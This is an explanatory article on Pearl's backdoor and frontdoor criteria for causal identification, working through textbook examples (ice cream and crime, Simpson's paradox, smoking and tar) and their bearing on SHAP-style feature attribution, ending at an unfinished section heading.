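# Pearl's backdoor and frontdoor criteria and their use in explaining model predictions

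## What is the difference between observing a feature and changing it?

The backdoor criterion and the frontdoor criterion are two tests on a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which arrows run from cause to effect and never form a cycle. When a graph passes one of them, an analyst can work out how changing one variable would affect another, using only data from a world in which nobody changed anything. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, presented both to statisticians. His opening example concerns farmers who insist on deciding for themselves which plots to fumigate, so that a plain comparison of treated and untreated plots would mislead. Machine-learning researchers have since borrowed the two tests to measure how features, concepts and prompts affect the output of a model. (The word "backdoor" here has nothing to do with the hidden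 triggers that attackers plant in models.)

Both tests depend on a distinction between finding that a variable has some value and giving it that value.

### Ice cream and crime

Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather increases both, although neither affects the other. *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's 2016 textbook, uses this example to distinguish observing a variable from changing it. A police chief who hears that ice cream shops had a record day should expect more crime, but closing the shops would not change the amount of crime. Temperature is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even if neither affects the other.

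The same textbook, *Causal Inference in Statistics*, also has a version of the story in equations. Let Z be the day's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, X the number of ice cream sales and Y the number of violent crimes. Then:

Z = U_Z

X = 4Z + U_X

Y = Z/10 + U_Y

The U terms represent everything else that affects each quantity, such as a holiday or a street festival. Together the equations form a structural causal model. In *Preliminaries*, the book's first chapter, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell define such a model as two sets of variables and a set of functions. The exogenous variables (the U's) come from outside the model, which doesn't include their causes. Each endogenous variable (here X, Y and Z) gets its value from a function of other variables in the model. A variable is a direct cause of another if it appears in the other's function.

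The causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its function. Leaving out the U's, the graph here is X ← Z → Y. Z is a parent of X and Y, and a variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows. The graph contains less information than the equations because it omits the 4 and the 1/10, but often the graph is all that anyone knows. For example, most people would agree that height affects performance in basketball, but few would try to quantify the effect.

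Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one. An arrow from X to Y would mean only that ice cream might affect crime, while omitting it rules out that effect. Using the simple graph also means assuming that the U's are independent of one another. If some outside factor influenced both sales and crime, Pearl would require the analyst to add it to the graph as a variable, even if it was not measured.

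### Setting a value from outside

In a structural causal model, the right-hand side of each equation determines the left, but not the reverse. Pearl treats each equation as a separate physical mechanism that keeps working when the others are changed, which makes it possible to calculate the result of an intervention. Setting X to a value x from outside, written do(X = x), means deleting the equation for X and replacing X with x in the remaining equations, which otherwise stay the same. On the graph, this removes every arrow into X. Closing the ice cream shops sets X to 0 whatever the weather, and the equation for crime is still Y = Z/10 + U_Y.

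Suppose that half the days in a year reach 50 degrees and half reach 90, that the U's for sales and crime average zero, and that they shift ice cream sales by only a few units. Sales then cluster around 200 on cool days and 360 on hot ones. The city averages 5 crimes on days with sales near 200 and 9 on days with sales near 360. If the city instead held sales at 360 every day, half the days would still be cool, and crime would average 7, the same as if it held sales at 200 or 0.

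Conditioning on X = x selects the cases in which X happened to equal x, without changing anything, and P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among those cases. Intervening sets X to x in every case, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution Y would then have. Pearl's note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* calls these "seeing" and "doing". Its examples are asking what a symptom indicates about a disease (seeing) and asking whether an aspirin would cure a headache (doing).

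If no arrow enters X, intervening on X removes no arrows, and P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y | X = x). Randomised experiments are designed to make the two distributions equal. When a coin toss decides who gets a drug, the patients' age and income cannot influence the treatment.

The do-operator is also an idealisation, because it sets X and changes nothing else directly. Real interventions can also have side effects. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell mention patients who have to take a drug despite their religious objections, which might affect recovery in a way that the drug alone would not. An analyst who expects such side effects has to include them in the model.

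### How association travels through a graph

Most graphs have more than three variables, and two variables may be associated through several paths at once. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path carries association depends on which of three ways it passes through each variable between its ends.

In a chain, A → B → C, the arrows all point the same way. For example, a light switch affects an electrical circuit, and the circuit affects a bulb. The circuit is a mediator, a variable on a directed path from cause to effect. Knowing the switch's position helps us guess whether the bulb is lit. But if we already know that the circuit is closed, the switch's position gives us no further information, so conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path.

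In a fork, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two, as temperature is of ice cream sales and crime. Conditioning on B blocks this path too. Among days that all reach 90 degrees, sales and crime still vary, but only because of U_X and U_Y, which are independent.

In a collider, A → B ← C, the path between A and C is blocked until we condition on B, whereas in a chain or a fork conditioning on B blocks the path. Suppose a college gives scholarships for musical talent or high grades, and the two are unrelated in the general population. Among scholarship holders they are related, because a student without musical talent must have high grades.

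Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate this last case with two fair coins and a bell that rings when at least one of them lands heads. If we don't know whether the bell rang, the chance that the first coin shows heads is 1/2, whatever the second coin shows. Once we know the bell rang, the chance is 2/3. It drops to 1/2 if we also learn that the second coin shows heads, and rises to 1 if the second coin shows tails. The coins are now dependent, although neither affects the other. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider has a weaker effect of the same kind. If we instead rely on a witness who always reports a real ring, but also reports a ring half the time when the bell is silent, the chance of heads on the first coin given a report is about 0.57. It falls to 0.5 if we also learn that the second coin shows heads.

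These cases combine into one rule. A set S of variables blocks a path if at least one of the following is true:

- the path contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C whose middle variable B is in S;
- the path contains a collider A → B ← C, and neither B nor any descendant of B is in S.

If S blocks every path between two variables, S d-separates them (the d is for "directional"), and they are independent conditional on S. If even one path is open, they remain associated given S, except in rare models where the influences cancel or are not passed along the whole path.

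DAGitty's tutorial *d-Separation Without Tears* uses the path x → r → s → t ← u → v → y, with a further arrow from t to a variable p. Without conditioning, the collider at t blocks the path, and x and y are independent. Conditioning on p opens the path at t and connects x to y, even though p is not on the path. Conditioning on r as well blocks the path again. An analyst who conditions on every available variable, thinking that more control is safer, can therefore create an association that was not there before.

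### When data and a graph are enough

Suppose now that the city never recorded the temperature, and that we can't rule out an arrow from ice cream to crime. Let every variable be either high or low, let half the days be hot, and let ice cream sales be high on exactly the hot days. In one possible city, crime depends only on the temperature, and is high on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool ones. In another, crime depends only on ice cream sales, and is high on 90% of days with high sales and 10% of days with low sales. The recorded data on sales and crime are identical in the two cities. But if the authorities forced sales to be high every day, crime would be high on half the days in the first city and on 90% of them in the second.

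In such a case the effect of X on Y is not identifiable. Pearl calls an effect identifiable if one can compute P(Y | do(X = x)) uniquely from any positive distribution of the observed variables that is compatible with the graph. "Positive" means that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. To show that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that, like the two cities, fit the same graph and data but give different effects. A larger sample would not help, because both cities would still produce the same records.

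*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not fully determine the results of interventions. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) say that the subject needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. A causal graph states such assumptions explicitly, so other people can dispute them. The backdoor criterion identifies graphs in which measuring the right variables is enough to determine an intervention's effect from observational data. The frontdoor criterion covers some graphs in which the confounder is unmeasured.

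### Explaining the outcome or explaining the model

Feature attribution is the task of saying how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it narrowly as splitting a single prediction into one number per feature. In many methods, the numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and a baseline, such as the model's average output. A large family of methods uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the expected output changes when the feature is added to each subset of the other features. SHAP is the best-known implementation.

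Suppose the police in the first example, with its 50-degree and 90-degree days, train a model to forecast crime from ice cream sales alone. Let Y be the number of crimes that take place and Ŷ the number the model predicts. The model would learn something close to Ŷ = X/40, where X is ice cream sales, and it would forecast well, giving 5 crimes for 200 sales and 9 for 360. On a hot day the output is 9 against an average of 7, so an attribution method assigns +2 to ice cream sales. This is correct as a statement about Ŷ, since entering a different sales figure changes the forecast, but it is false as a statement about Y because sales have no effect on crime.

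An analyst may want to explain either the model's prediction, Ŷ, or the real outcome, Y, and a variable that directly affects one need not directly affect the other. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) treats these as separate uses of a single method. To explain a model, the analyst replaces Y in the graph with Ŷ, which has no noise term of its own and whose parents are the model's inputs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued that the right choice depends on the application, and contrasted credit scoring with biological discovery. A rejected loan applicant has reason to ask about the lender's model, while a biologist usually cares about the organism and uses the model only to study it.

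Confusing the two can be expensive. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers of a subscription business and trained a model to predict who would renew. SHAP showed that reporting more bugs raised the predicted chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one had a slightly negative effect. The confounder was how much a customer needed the product, which was not an input to the model. Customers who needed it more were more likely both to report bugs and to renew. This confounding doesn't matter for a revenue forecast, but a manager who used the SHAP chart to decide how to improve retention would wrongly conclude that more bugs would help.

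The two kinds of explanation differ in other ways too. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) simulated data from five small graphs, trained a tree-based model on the data, and scored the features with a version of SHAP. They then compared the scores with the effect of intervening, which they define as the average of Y under do(X = +1) minus its average under do(X = −1), with X standardised.

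| Graph | Feature | High attribution for Ŷ? | Does changing it change Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X | Yes | Yes |
| X ← Z → Y | X | No | No |
| X → M → Y | M | Yes | Yes |
| X → M → Y | X | No | Yes |
| Y → X | X | Yes | No |
| X → C ← Y | C | Yes | No |

The blocking rule explains both low scores. In the fork, the model also has Z as an input, and the feature X adds no information about Y once Z is known. If Z had been missing, as product need was in the subscription example, X would have scored high. In the chain, M blocks the path in the same way, so the model doesn't need X even though changing X would change Y a good deal. A low attribution is therefore not evidence that a feature has no effect. In the last two rows, the feature is a consequence of the outcome, as a fever is of an infection, so it predicts the outcome well but changing it does not change the outcome. In the collider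 graph, X is independent of Y, but by the same blocking rule, a model that has both X and C as inputs can predict Y better by using X too.

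## Which variables satisfy the backdoor criterion, and why does adjusting for them work?

If the city in the ice cream example had compared only days of equal temperature, the link between sales and crime would have vanished. Statisticians call this adjusting for temperature. It also works when X really does affect Y and a confounder merely distorts the size or the direction of the effect. *Causal Inference in Statistics* has an invented study of 700 patients, half of whom chose to take a new drug:

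| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
| Women | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| Everyone | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

Overall, the drug takers recovered at a lower rate than those who didn't take the drug, but within each sex they recovered at a higher rate. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. In the textbook's example, oestrogen makes recovery less likely with or without the drug, and women were much more likely than men to take the drug. Sex is therefore a confounder, and the drug takers did worse overall because three quarters of them were women.

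### The adjustment formula

Let X = 1 mean that a patient takes the drug and Y = 1 that the patient recovers. Let Z be the patient's sex. The graph has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. We want to compare the recovery rate if everyone took the drug, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), with the rate if nobody did, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)).

Either intervention cuts the arrow Z → X. *The Effects of Interventions* derives the answer from two quantities that stay the same after the cut. One is the share of men and women, since giving people a drug doesn't change their sex:

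P(z | do(x)) = P(z)

The other is the recovery rate for each combination of sex and treatment. Recovery depends on sex and treatment through the same mechanism as before, whether patients chose the drug or somebody gave it to them:

P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z)

The overall recovery rate under the intervention is an average of the rates for men and women, weighted by their shares. Substituting the two equations into that average gives the adjustment formula:

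P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

Everything on the right-hand side can come from the recorded data. The ordinary conditional probability is almost the same sum, P(y | x) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z | x), and differs only in its weights. In the drug study it gives women a weight of 75% among those who took the drug and 23% among those who didn't. The adjustment formula uses the women's share of all 700 patients, 49%, in both cases:

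P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 = 0.832

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 = 0.7818

So the drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.0502, or about five patients in every hundred. (The exact counts, without rounding to whole percentages, give 0.0537.)

### The same numbers with blood pressure

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell then reuse the figures, but suppose that the study recorded each patient's blood pressure at the end of the treatment instead of their sex. Among patients who took the drug, 234 of the 270 with low blood pressure recovered, as did 55 of the 80 with high blood pressure. Among those who didn't, the figures were 81 of 87 and 192 of 263. The drug helps by lowering blood pressure, but it is also toxic. Blood pressure is now a mediator, so the graph is X → Z → Y with a further arrow X → Y for the toxic effect.

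No arrow enters X, so intervening on X removes no arrows from the graph, and the unadjusted comparison is correct. Among patients who took the drug, 83% recovered, compared with 78% of those who did not, a benefit of about 0.046. Adjusting for blood pressure would give −0.054 instead, and a doctor who relied on that estimate would withhold a useful drug.

The faulty step is the equation P(z | do(x)) = P(z). In the whole study 51% of patients ended up with low blood pressure, but among those who took the drug 77% did, and that is the share to expect if everyone took it. The adjustment formula uses 51% instead, which removes the benefit of lower blood pressure and leaves only the toxic effect. Since both stories have the same numbers, an analyst can't choose the right calculation by running a statistical test on them.

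### The criterion and its proof

In the first story the analyst adjusts for the only parent of X. Adjusting for all of X's parents always works, because their influence on X is exactly what the intervention removes. Often, though, nobody has measured some of the parents. The backdoor criterion, which Pearl first published in 1993 and restated in the 1995 paper, identifies other variables that can take their place. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion relative to X and Y if:

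- no variable in Z is a descendant of X; and
- Z blocks every backdoor path, which is a path from X to Y that begins with an arrow into X.

The name comes from picturing such paths as entering X through the back door. If Z meets both conditions, it is called an adjustment set, and the effect of X on Y is identifiable and given by the adjustment formula, where z ranges over every combination of values of the variables in Z. In the blood pressure story there are no backdoor paths to block, so Z can be empty and the formula reduces to P(y | x).

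To prove this, start from the version that adjusts for the parents of X, and write t for their values. Then split each term according to the value of Z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σt P(y | x, t) P(t) = Σt Σz P(y | x, t, z) P(z | x, t) P(t)

Because Z blocks the backdoor paths, the parents give no further information about Y once we know X and Z, so P(y | x, t, z) equals P(y | x, z). Because Z contains no descendant of X, X gives no further information about Z once we know the parents, so P(z | x, t) equals P(z | t). Summing P(z | t) P(t) over t leaves P(z), and the result is

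P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

The parents have dropped out of the formula, so it doesn't matter whether anyone measured them.

### Checking candidate sets

*The Effects of Interventions* describes another drug study, in which socioeconomic status affects both a patient's weight and the choice to take the drug, and weight affects recovery. The study recorded weight but not status. The only backdoor path is drug ← status → weight → recovery. Adjusting for weight is enough because weight is not a descendant of the drug and, as the middle of a chain, it blocks this path. This works even though weight has no influence on who takes the drug. Adjusting for status would also have worked if the study had recorded it. The two adjustments would then have to agree on the drug's effect if the graph were correct, so an analyst could reject the graph if they clearly disagreed in a large data set.

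Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, came to the criterion because the partial dependence plot, a popular picture of how a model responds to a feature, uses the same formula. One of their example graphs has a variable C that affects both X and Y. C has two causes of its own: A, which also affects X, and B, which also affects Y. X and Y both affect a further variable, D. Four backdoor paths run from X to Y:

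- X ← C → Y
- X ← A → C → Y
- X ← C ← B → Y
- X ← A → C ← B → Y

| Candidate set | Satisfies the criterion? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | No | X ← C → Y is open |
| C | No | Conditioning on C opens X ← A → C ← B → Y |
| A, B | No | X ← C → Y is open |
| A, C | Yes | C blocks the paths on which it is not a collider, and A blocks X ← A → C ← B → Y |
| B, C | Yes | As above, with B in place of A |
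| A, C, D | No | D is a descendant of X |

Adjusting only for C because it is a common cause of X and Y would give a biased estimate. Leaving C out because it is a collider would also give a biased estimate, since every valid adjustment set contains C. Whether a variable is a collider depends on the path, so the analyst has to check each path separately. Software such as DAGitty can do this automatically once someone has drawn the graph.

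### Good and bad controls

Social scientists often call the variables they adjust for "controls". Many of their textbooks recommend controlling for variables settled before the treatment and leaving out those the treatment could have affected. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) work through 18 small graphs in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* and conclude that some variables of the first kind should be left out and some of the second kind can be included.

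Their first counterexample is the path X ← U1 → Z ← U2 → Y, with U1 and U2 unmeasured. Z is a collider, so the path is closed and the plain comparison of X and Y is already correct. Adjusting for Z opens the path and biases the estimate, even though Z looks like a confounder because it comes before the treatment and is correlated with both X and Y. This error is called M-bias because the graph looks like an M when drawn with the U's on top. In a linear model with standardised variables, the formula in Cinelli and colleagues' appendix implies that adjusting for Z shifts the estimate by about −0.07 if each of the path's four arrows has a strength of 0.5, and by about −0.32 if each has a strength of 0.7.

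Research on social influence can run into M-bias. Suppose we want to know whether one person's civic engagement leads another to become engaged later. Each person's altruism affects both their own engagement and whether the two become friends. A researcher who studies only pairs of friends has conditioned on friendship, a collider, and may find "contagion" where there is none. If friendship also directly affects the second person's engagement, the estimate is biased whether or not we adjust for friendship, and we can't tell from the graph alone which bias is larger.

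Adjusting for a cause of X can also increase bias. Suppose an unmeasured U affects both X and Y, and Z directly affects only X. Adjusting for Z does not block X ← U → Y. It removes some of the variation in X that is unrelated to U, so U accounts for a larger share of what remains. In the linear case, this divides the original bias by 1 minus the square of the strength of Z → X. With a strength of 0.8, the bias becomes almost three times as large.

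Mediators and their descendants are the obvious post-treatment variables to avoid adjusting for, since conditioning on a descendant partly conditions on the mediator. A variable affected by both the treatment and another cause of the outcome is easier to overlook. For example, babies born to smokers have a higher risk of dying than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight the relationship reverses. Cinelli and colleagues think collider bias is a plausible explanation. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do birth defects and malnutrition, which also raise mortality. A low-weight baby whose mother didn't smoke is more likely to have one of those other problems, so the reversal isn't evidence that smoking protects small babies.

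Selecting data by a consequence of the outcome can also bias the estimate. Historical records suggest that men in Britain and the United States became shorter during the nineteenth century, while childhood nutrition improved. Many of those records come from armies. If taller men had better prospects in civilian life, fewer of them would have enlisted. An analyst who uses army records would then be conditioning on enlistment, a descendant of height, even without adding it to a regression.

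Some controls affect precision but not bias. Adjusting for a variable that influences only the outcome Y tends to make the estimate more precise because it explains some of the variation in Y, while adjusting for a variable that influences only X tends to make the estimate less precise. When several adjustment sets are valid, Cinelli and colleagues therefore recommend the variables closer to the outcome.

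### Valid sets that fail the criterion

The backdoor criterion is sufficient for adjustment to work, but not necessary. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) gives the example of a drug X, an outcome Y measured soon afterwards, and long-term alcohol abuse Z. In this example, the drinking began after the drug was taken and was influenced by it, but had no time to damage the liver before the outcome was measured. The graph is Z ← X → Y. Z fails the criterion because it is a descendant of X. But once we know X, Z gives no information about Y, so P(y | x, z) equals P(y | x), and adjusting for Z gives the same correct effect as not adjusting.

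Their complete adjustment criterion covers such cases. For a single treatment variable X, a set Z satisfies it if:

- Z contains no variable that lies on a directed path from X to Y, other than possibly X's harmless descendants off those paths, and no descendant of such a variable; and
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that is not a directed path from X to Y.

For this purpose, a directed path from X to Y includes Y but not X. A descendant of X is therefore allowed if it is neither on such a path nor a descendant of a variable on one. The alcohol variable is allowed, but blood pressure in the drug example is not.

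Shpitser and colleagues proved that the adjustment formula gives the right answer in every model with a given graph if Z satisfies this criterion, and a wrong answer in at least one such model if it doesn't. They also proved that removing all descendants of X from a valid set leaves a set that satisfies the backdoor criterion. An analyst who uses only Pearl's simpler test may therefore reject some valid sets, but will never miss an effect that adjustment could identify.

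Another of their results helps when the arrows among the background variables are uncertain. If some valid set exists among the measured variables, then it also works to adjust for all measured ancestors of X and Y except X, Y and everything on the directed paths between them. In some graphs no adjustment set exists, but the effect is still identifiable by another formula, such as the frontdoor formula.

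### Positivity and missing confounders

A set of variables can satisfy the backdoor criterion and still be useless for adjustment with the data at hand. The adjustment formula uses P(y | x, z) for every value z that occurs, so each of those values has to occur together with x. This requirement, called positivity or overlap, fails in the two cities of the previous section, where ice cream sales were high on exactly the hot days. Temperature satisfies the backdoor criterion there, but recording it would not have helped, because neither city ever had a cool day with high sales. Positivity can't be checked from the graph, because the arrows don't show which combinations of values occur.

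Rare combinations cause problems too. The adjustment formula can be rewritten as

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(x, y, z) / P(x | z)

where P(x | z), the propensity score, is the chance that someone with Z = z receives treatment x. When that chance is small, a few people have to represent many. In the drug study, the 87 men who took the drug stand in for all 357 men, or about four men each. If only one man had taken it, his recovery or failure to recover would have determined the estimate for half the population.

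An analyst who adjusts for more variables to catch every confounder may end up with too few comparable cases, because twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations of values. Imbens (2019) complains in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* that discussions of causal graphs leave out this problem, known as lack of overlap, although it is prominent in practice.

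The criterion also can't detect a confounder missing from the graph. Data can sometimes refute a graph, as when two adjustment sets that the graph implies are valid give different estimates, but data that fit a graph don't prove it right. Analysts can calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion and judge whether one that strong is plausible. Cinelli and colleagues suggest comparing its strength with that of the measured confounders.

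### Ignorability and the dispute over graphs

Many statisticians and economists arrive at the adjustment formula without a graph. They use the potential-outcome framework, which is associated with the statistician Donald Rubin. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, and we only ever observe one of them. The key assumption is ignorability, also called unconfoundedness: among patients with the same value of Z, who gets the drug is independent of the potential outcomes. In symbols,

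X ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1)) | Z

Under this assumption, the patients with Z = z who took the drug are representative of all patients with Z = z. Their recovery rate, P(y | X = 1, z), is therefore the rate the whole group would have had if everyone in it had taken the drug. Averaging over the groups gives the adjustment formula again.

Pearl's 1995 paper describes the backdoor criterion as equivalent to ignorability. Shpitser and colleagues showed that, for a given graph, Z satisfies their complete criterion exactly when each potential outcome is independent of X given Z in every model, which is also exactly when the adjustment formula is correct in every model. The backdoor criterion therefore implies ignorability, but ignorability can hold without it, as in the alcohol example.

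The two traditions disagree about how researchers should judge whether the assumption holds. Imbens quotes Pearl's view that "no mortal" can judge ignorability directly, even in simple problems, because it concerns outcomes that nobody has observed. With a graph, the researcher can instead consider one arrow at a time. Imbens agrees that graphs often present assumptions clearly, but doubts that researchers can defend the graphs they draw, because it is hard to convince an audience that an arrow is absent when anyone can easily argue that it might exist.

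In Pearl's fumigation example, the bird population affects the eelworms at the end of the season but has no direct effect on the crop. Imbens objects that birds might eat the seeds, which would add an arrow from birds to yield. The unmeasured bird population would then be a common cause of the yield and the end-of-season eelworm population, and Pearl's paper says that the effect of fumigation on yield can't be estimated if those two are confounded.

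This is a serious objection to many graphs, but it also applies to analyses without one. Ignorability also rules out unmeasured confounders, so a researcher who assumes it has to believe that all the relevant arrows are absent, even if no one has drawn them. In 1995, Imbens and Rubin warned that graphs "can easily lull the researcher into a false sense of confidence". In a 2014 post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl blamed that warning for starting a culture of avoiding graphs in economics.

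In *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, Pearl (2020) replied that structural causal models include potential outcomes and add graphical tools, so it makes no sense to prefer the framework with fewer tools. He also argued that economists cannot reliably tell good controls from bad ones without graphs. M-bias supports this, since the graph corrects the wrong answer that the rule about pre-treatment variables gives. Imbens also complained that the literature on graphs consists largely of "toy" models with few substantive applications. Pearl saw "much truth" in this, but attributed the shortage in economics to the warnings against graphs and pointed out that epidemiologists use them routinely.

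Pearl and Imbens also disagree about which variables can be causes. Imbens doubts that do(obesity = x) has a definite meaning, because losing weight through diet, exercise or surgery may affect health differently. Pearl answers that the operator describes an idealised change in obesity itself, however it comes about, and that scientists sensibly discuss the damage earthquakes cause, though nobody can assign an earthquake. Imbens's objection matters in practice when choosing an adjustment set, because diet may be a confounder if it influenced a patient's weight before the treatment, or a mediator if the treatment works by changing it. The backdoor criterion supports adjusting for diet in the first case and rules it out in the second.

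## How does the frontdoor criterion work when the confounder is not measured?

If an unmeasured variable U directly affects both X and Y, no adjustment set exists, because only conditioning on U would block the path X ← U → Y. *The Effects of Interventions* recounts how the tobacco industry used this problem before 1970, suggesting that some genotype causes both lung cancer and an inborn craving for nicotine. Smokers would then get more cancer even if smoking were harmless. Data on smoking and cancer could not rule this out, since nobody had measured the genotype.

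When the confounder is not measured, an analyst can use the frontdoor criterion, the other test in Pearl's 1995 paper, by measuring a mediator, such as the tar in a smoker's lungs. This is compatible with the usual advice against adjusting for anything the treatment affects, because the analyst uses the mediator in two separate steps and does not simply add it to the adjustment set.

### The conditions and the formula

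A set of variables M satisfies the frontdoor criterion relative to X and Y if:

- M intercepts every directed path from X to Y;
- no unblocked backdoor path joins X to M; and
- X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y.

The smoking graph is X → M → Y, with arrows from the genotype (U) to both smoking (X) and cancer (Y). Smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar (M), so M intercepts the only directed path from X to Y. The collider at Y blocks the only backdoor path from smoking to tar, X ← U → Y ← M. Conditioning on smoking blocks the only backdoor path from tar to cancer, M ← X ← U → Y. The genotype can affect smoking and cancer to any degree, but it must not affect tar except through smoking.

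When the criterion holds, the effect of X on Y is identifiable and given by the frontdoor formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σm P(m | x) Σx' P(y | m, x') P(x')

The formula chains together two backdoor adjustments. The effect of smoking on tar needs no adjustment, because no backdoor path between them is open:

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

The effect of tar on cancer does need one, and smoking is a valid adjustment set:

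P(y | do(m)) = Σx' P(y | m, x') P(x')

Now suppose we set X to x. This produces each tar level m with probability P(m | do(x)). Since smoking affects cancer only through tar, and tar has no other link to the genotype once we control smoking, cancer then occurs at the same rate as if we had set the tar level ourselves:

P(y | do(x)) = Σm P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(m))

Substituting the two adjustments gives the frontdoor formula.

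The inner sum runs over x' and not x because smoking plays two roles. The x in P(m | x) is the value we impose, and it affects only how much tar people get. The x' is the habit people would have had anyway, which carries information about their genotype. Making everyone smoke doesn't change their genotypes, so the inner sum has to weight smokers and nonsmokers by their shares of the actual population. If we wrote x in both places, we would get Σm P(m | x) P(y | m, x), which equals P(y | x), the naive comparison we were trying to avoid.

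Pearl's first proof makes this exact by eliminating U. If we could observe the genotype, the effect would be

P(y | do(x)) = Σm P(m | x) Σu P(y | m, u) P(u)

Once we know whether someone smokes, their tar level gives no further information about their genotype. And once we know the tar level and the genotype, smoking gives no further information about cancer. So

P(y | m, x') = Σu P(y | m, u) P(u | x')

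Averaging both sides over x', with weights P(x'), turns P(u | x') into P(u). The unmeasurable sum over u therefore equals the measurable sum over x'.

### Smoking, tar and cancer

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate the formula with an invented study of 800,000 people at high risk of cancer. The numbers are in thousands:

| | Tar | No tar | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 57 of 380 have cancer (15%) | 2 of 20 have cancer (10%) | 59 of 400 have cancer (14.75%) |
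| Nonsmokers | 19 of 20 have cancer (95%) | 342 of 380 have cancer (90%) | 361 of 400 have cancer (90.25%) |

In the textbook's example, tobacco lobbyists point out that smokers have far less cancer than nonsmokers, whether or not they have tar. Their opponents reply that 95% of smokers have tar, compared with 5% of nonsmokers, and that among both smokers and nonsmokers, the cancer rate is 5 percentage points higher for people with tar.

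The frontdoor formula decides between them, provided the graph is right. Half the population smokes, so the inner sum for each tar level is:

P(cancer | do(tar)) = 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.55

P(cancer | do(no tar)) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.50

Weighting these by how often each habit leads to tar gives:

P(cancer | do(smoking)) = 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.5475

P(cancer | do(no smoking)) = 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.5025

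Smoking therefore raises the risk of cancer by 4.5 percentage points, whereas the naive comparison suggests that it lowers the risk by 75.5 points. Adjusting for tar in the ordinary way would be even less accurate, because comparing smokers with nonsmokers at the same tar level suggests that smoking lowers the risk by 80 points.

These three figures are related. The naive difference of −75.5 points is the sum of +4.5 points, which pass through tar, and −80 points, which remain when tar is held fixed. The graph has no arrow from smoking to cancer, so the 80 points can only come from the genotype, which in this invented population must make people smoke and also protect them from cancer. The data alone don't show this. Someone who believed that smoking protects the lungs directly could look at the same table and credit some or all of the 80 points to smoking. (The authors chose absurd numbers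 on purpose, to show how badly a naive reading can go wrong.)

### The do-calculus

To chain the two adjustments, we replaced "tar is observed to be m" with "tar is set to m" and then ignored the intervention on smoking. Pearl's paper gives general rules for such steps, called the do-calculus. Each rule applies after an intervention do(x), so it uses a graph without the arrows into X. W stands for any other variables that we condition on.

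- **Ignoring an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Z from Y in that graph.
- **Exchanging an action for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Z from Y after we also remove the arrows out of Z. Only backdoor paths from Z are then left, so the rule requires all of them to be blocked.
- **Ignoring an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Z from Y after we also remove the arrows into Z. (If Z is a set, the arrows into any of its members that are ancestors of W stay in place.)

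Deriving the backdoor formula takes two of these rules. We split P(y | do(x)) by the values of the adjustment set Z, replace do(x) with x in P(y | do(x), z), and drop do(x) from P(z | do(x)). Deriving the frontdoor formula takes a few more steps of the same kind.

The rules are enough to derive every identifiable effect, though Pearl did not know this in 1995. Wang and colleagues credit papers from 2002 and 2006 with turning them into a procedure, the ID algorithm, that derives any effect identifiable from a causal graph. The algorithm's formulas can be unwieldy. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) cites work by Mao and Little, who showed that many larger graphs reduce to the ordinary frontdoor graph and argued that the frontdoor formula is sometimes more practical than the algorithm's.

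### When a condition fails

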